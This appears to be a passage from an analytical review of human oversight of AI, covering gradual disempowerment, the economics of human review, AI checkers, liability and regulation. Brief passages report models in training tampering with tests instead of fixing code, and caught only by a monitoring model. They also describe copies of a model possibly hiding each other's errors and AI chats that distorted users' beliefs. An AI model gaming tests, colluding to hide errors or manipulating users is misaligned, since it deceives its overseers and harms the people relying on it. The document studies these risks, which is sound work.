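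Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so good institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote, and governments spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers defend pensions because they expect to retire, and that a government with automated police would have less to fear from ignoring voters. Norway and pensioners show that people can keep their influence without being economically useful, but both examples come from societies that still need most people.

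People might also keep influence by owning shares in the companies that profit from AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's counterexample of English landowners, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

This claim differs from the one about reviewers. A country could have a person approve every AI decision and still ignore what its people want. It could also drop nearly all its reviewers and still hold free elections and tax the profits from AI.

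Competition connects the two claims. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to companies that hand decisions to AI. Each reviewer who leaves is also one fewer person who could refuse an order. That loss matters little when the reviewer reads mammograms, but a great deal when the reviewer is a police officer, a judge or a soldier. A society could therefore automate most review jobs without much political risk if it kept people in those three positions.

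Competition can remove oversight only if firms are free to drop it. Airlines compete fiercely, but none can save money by flying a large jet with one pilot, because the rule requiring two binds them all. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such rules won't last. Companies that gain from automation can use their growing wealth to lobby for looser rules and change public opinion, which makes them richer still. They also warn that using one institution to protect people from another can backfire. For example, if people lose their wages and live on government payments, they depend on the state while it depends less on them.

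### Does cheap output make checking more valuable?

When the price of one thing falls, the things people use with it often become more valuable. Catalini and colleagues' own model predicts this for human checking, because automated work and checking are complements in its production formula. An hour of an expert's time is worth more when there is more AI work for the expert to approve.

This complementarity is economic, and it doesn't mean that a person makes any given output more accurate. In the break-even rule, the benefit of one review doesn't depend on how many outputs the firm produces. If a firm produces eight times as much work while its error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, it has 20% fewer errors in total, and each review prevents only a tenth of the loss it did before. Cheap output increases the demand for reviewers only if errors stay common or expensive enough, and people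 can still find them.

Other economists disagree about how long people will be needed. Catalini and colleagues report that Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb conclude that flexible human judgement becomes more valuable as AI tools improve, which makes full automation less likely. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI can take over a judgement as soon as someone finds a way to measure it. They expect the value of checking to go to "a progressively narrower set of global super-experts". So even if checking becomes more valuable, it may provide work for only a few highly paid people.

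In Pascual Restrepo's model, as Catalini and colleagues describe it, AI eventually does everything that growth requires. Total wages end up at least as high as before, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. In such an economy, losing human reviewers would not reduce output, and the main worry would be people's loss of influence, which Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Can AI check AI?

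If people can't keep up with the checking, firms can pay for AI checkers, which get cheaper as computing does. Catalini and colleagues call this a false-confidence trap. An AI that learned from the same data as the one it checks may accept the same plausible mistakes, so firms would record more verified work while hidden errors accumulated. They assume this effect is large but don't estimate its size.

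AI reviewers do have overlapping blind spots. In the peer-review study, two AI reviewers of the same paper repeated each other far more often than two human reviewers did. But an AI with blind spots can still be a better checker than a person. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. People also did worse than usual on the commands the classifier missed, so a human checker doesn't necessarily have different blind spots.

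Catalini and colleagues themselves mention a case in which AI checking worked. During training on programming tasks, some AI models learned to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the code. Researchers could detect the tampering only because a second model was reading the reasoning of the model being trained.

Jain and colleagues review several other methods that keep a person as the final judge and use AI to help. In one, an AI critic points out flaws in another AI's work. A critic called CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. In another method, AI models debate each other in front of a human judge. Debate has helped only when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

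If a person can't improve on an AI checker, giving that person the final word may make the result worse. Fagan cites the legal scholar Orly Lobel among those who want the law to remove people from decisions in some areas because human oversight there causes more problems than it solves. Removing people makes sense where someone can measure the errors of both the person and the AI, and where a responsible organisation can still stop the system. It is riskier where an AI might hide its errors on purpose, because two copies of the same model could hide each other's errors without this showing in their measured accuracy.

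Some work avoids the problem because checking it is far easier than doing it. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a suitable computer language, a simple program can check every step. A person then only has to confirm that the AI proved the intended statement.

### People as the authority on what people want

Jain and colleagues start from the view that human feedback is critical for aligning AI with human values. A stronger version is that people will always be the authority on what they want, even if AI comes to know more than they do about everything else. If so, some human review would remain necessary however accurate AI became.

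This argument applies to only part of review work. Whether a scan shows a tumour, two drugs interact or a command deletes a database is a question of fact, which an AI can answer better than people can. People's wishes matter for questions such as how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra cancer found, but a screening programme can decide that once and apply the answer to thousands of scans. The argument therefore supports human control over goals and limits much more than human approval of each output.

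People have an authority over their own wishes that no AI can replace. A patient choosing between surgery and drugs has it, as does a programmer deciding whether a planned feature is the one they wanted, but an insurer's doctor has no such authority over what the patient wants. Most reviewers in cockpits, clinics and claims departments check work on behalf of other people, so the argument gives them little protection.

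Even when people judge for themselves, their approval can be a poor guide to what they want. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

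These were consumer chats, and the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, so the results may not carry over to professional review. But they suggest that a person can approve every message and still not express their own wishes. Sharma and colleagues connect this to gradual disempowerment. They expect teams of people and AI to outcompete people working alone before AI replaces people outright, and the work of those teams may not reflect the values of the people in them.

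### Making firms pay for the harm

Catalini and colleagues want companies that deploy highly autonomous AI to carry compulsory insurance or set aside money in proportion to the harm they could cause. A firm that had to pay for all the harm its AI caused to society would keep its reviewer as long as review was worthwhile for society. Liability also withstands competition better than voluntary care does, because a rival that skips the checks must pay for its errors and so loses its cost advantage.

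That works only if someone notices the harm and can trace it to a firm that can pay. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets uses an AI that has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster. The expected loss to society is $100,000 a year, but the firm can't lose more than its $10 million, so its own expected loss is only $1,000. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would correct this, since the premium would have to be at least about $100,000 a year.

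But the insurer would need to know the odds, and nobody can measure the rate of very rare disasters well. If thousands of firms used the same AI model, a single fault could lead them all to make claims at once. Catalini and colleagues want governments to require standard incident reports and records of what AI systems do, so that insurers can price the risk. They accept that private insurers may never be able to cover the most capable systems. Taxpayers would then bear much of the loss, and firms would again have too little reason to be careful.

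Tracing harm to a firm may become harder too. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, collects subscriptions and keeps running after the record of its owner is lost. Owners might also hide their connection to such a system to avoid tax or regulation. Fagan would give the system to whoever first takes control of it, and would pay a bounty if it cost more to take over than it was worth. That would give courts someone to hold responsible for later harm, but victims of earlier harm might still have nobody to sue.

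Even a perfect liability rule wouldn't guarantee jobs for human reviewers. A firm that pays for its errors will buy the cheapest review that works, and the reviewer may be another AI. Liability therefore addresses the fear that work will go unchecked much better than the fear that people will lose influence.

States can apply these rules to foreign companies that want to sell to their citizens. Catalini and colleagues propose that democracies jointly restrict AI services that lack a safety certificate, so that access to their markets rewards careful firms. A large enough group of democracies could make this work for commercial products, but it would have little control over what a rival government uses at home or in its army.

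They also model competition between states as a race that pushes safety to a minimum. Each state's payoff is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and they assume that safety slows progress. But the payoff leaves out the harm from accidents, so in this model a state would neglect safety even if it didn't care about its rival. If a government expected a serious accident at home to harm it more than a delay, it would have its own reason to be careful, whatever its rivals did.

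### Paying for checks with public money

When one company discovers how an AI system fails, every other user of that system can benefit. Each company therefore has too little reason to look for failures and a reason to hide the ones it finds. Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund failure registries, shared tests, and independent researchers who try to break widely used systems. They also want governments to fund simulators in which people could gain the experience that entry-level jobs used to provide.

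Competition is unlikely to undermine public funding, because the funding puts no firm that uses AI at a disadvantage. Other countries could use the results for free, but the country that paid for them would still benefit from knowing which systems fail. Companies may resist reporting their failures, so a registry would probably need legal force. Developers could also train their systems on public tests, which would make the scores misleading, so governments would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, as airports do with fake images of weapons.

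Catalini and colleagues acknowledge a limit to simulators. If someone can simulate a task perfectly, an AI can learn it in the simulator. People would still need to handle the failures that nobody thought to simulate, which is also what Bainbridge expected simulators to teach worst.

### Oversight as a political commitment

A society can choose to keep people in control even where their involvement makes the result less accurate. Democracies hold elections so that the people who live under a government can remove it, not because voters know more than experts.

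A country could keep people in control without having a person approve each output. It could inspect AI systems and keep the power to shut them down, much as California does with driverless cars.

Kulveit and colleagues regard compulsory human oversight as a stopgap. Companies gain more by evading a rule when it costs more to follow. If only some countries accept that cost, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. An international agreement is therefore more likely to last if it requires inexpensive measures, such as incident reports and a working off switch, than if it requires a person to approve every decision.

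Countries also need to be able to check whether others are keeping their promises. An inspector can test whether an off switch works, but can't easily tell whether officials read what they sign. Armed forces would be the hardest case because they keep their systems secret. Also, a commander who waits for a person to approve each step may lose to one who doesn't.
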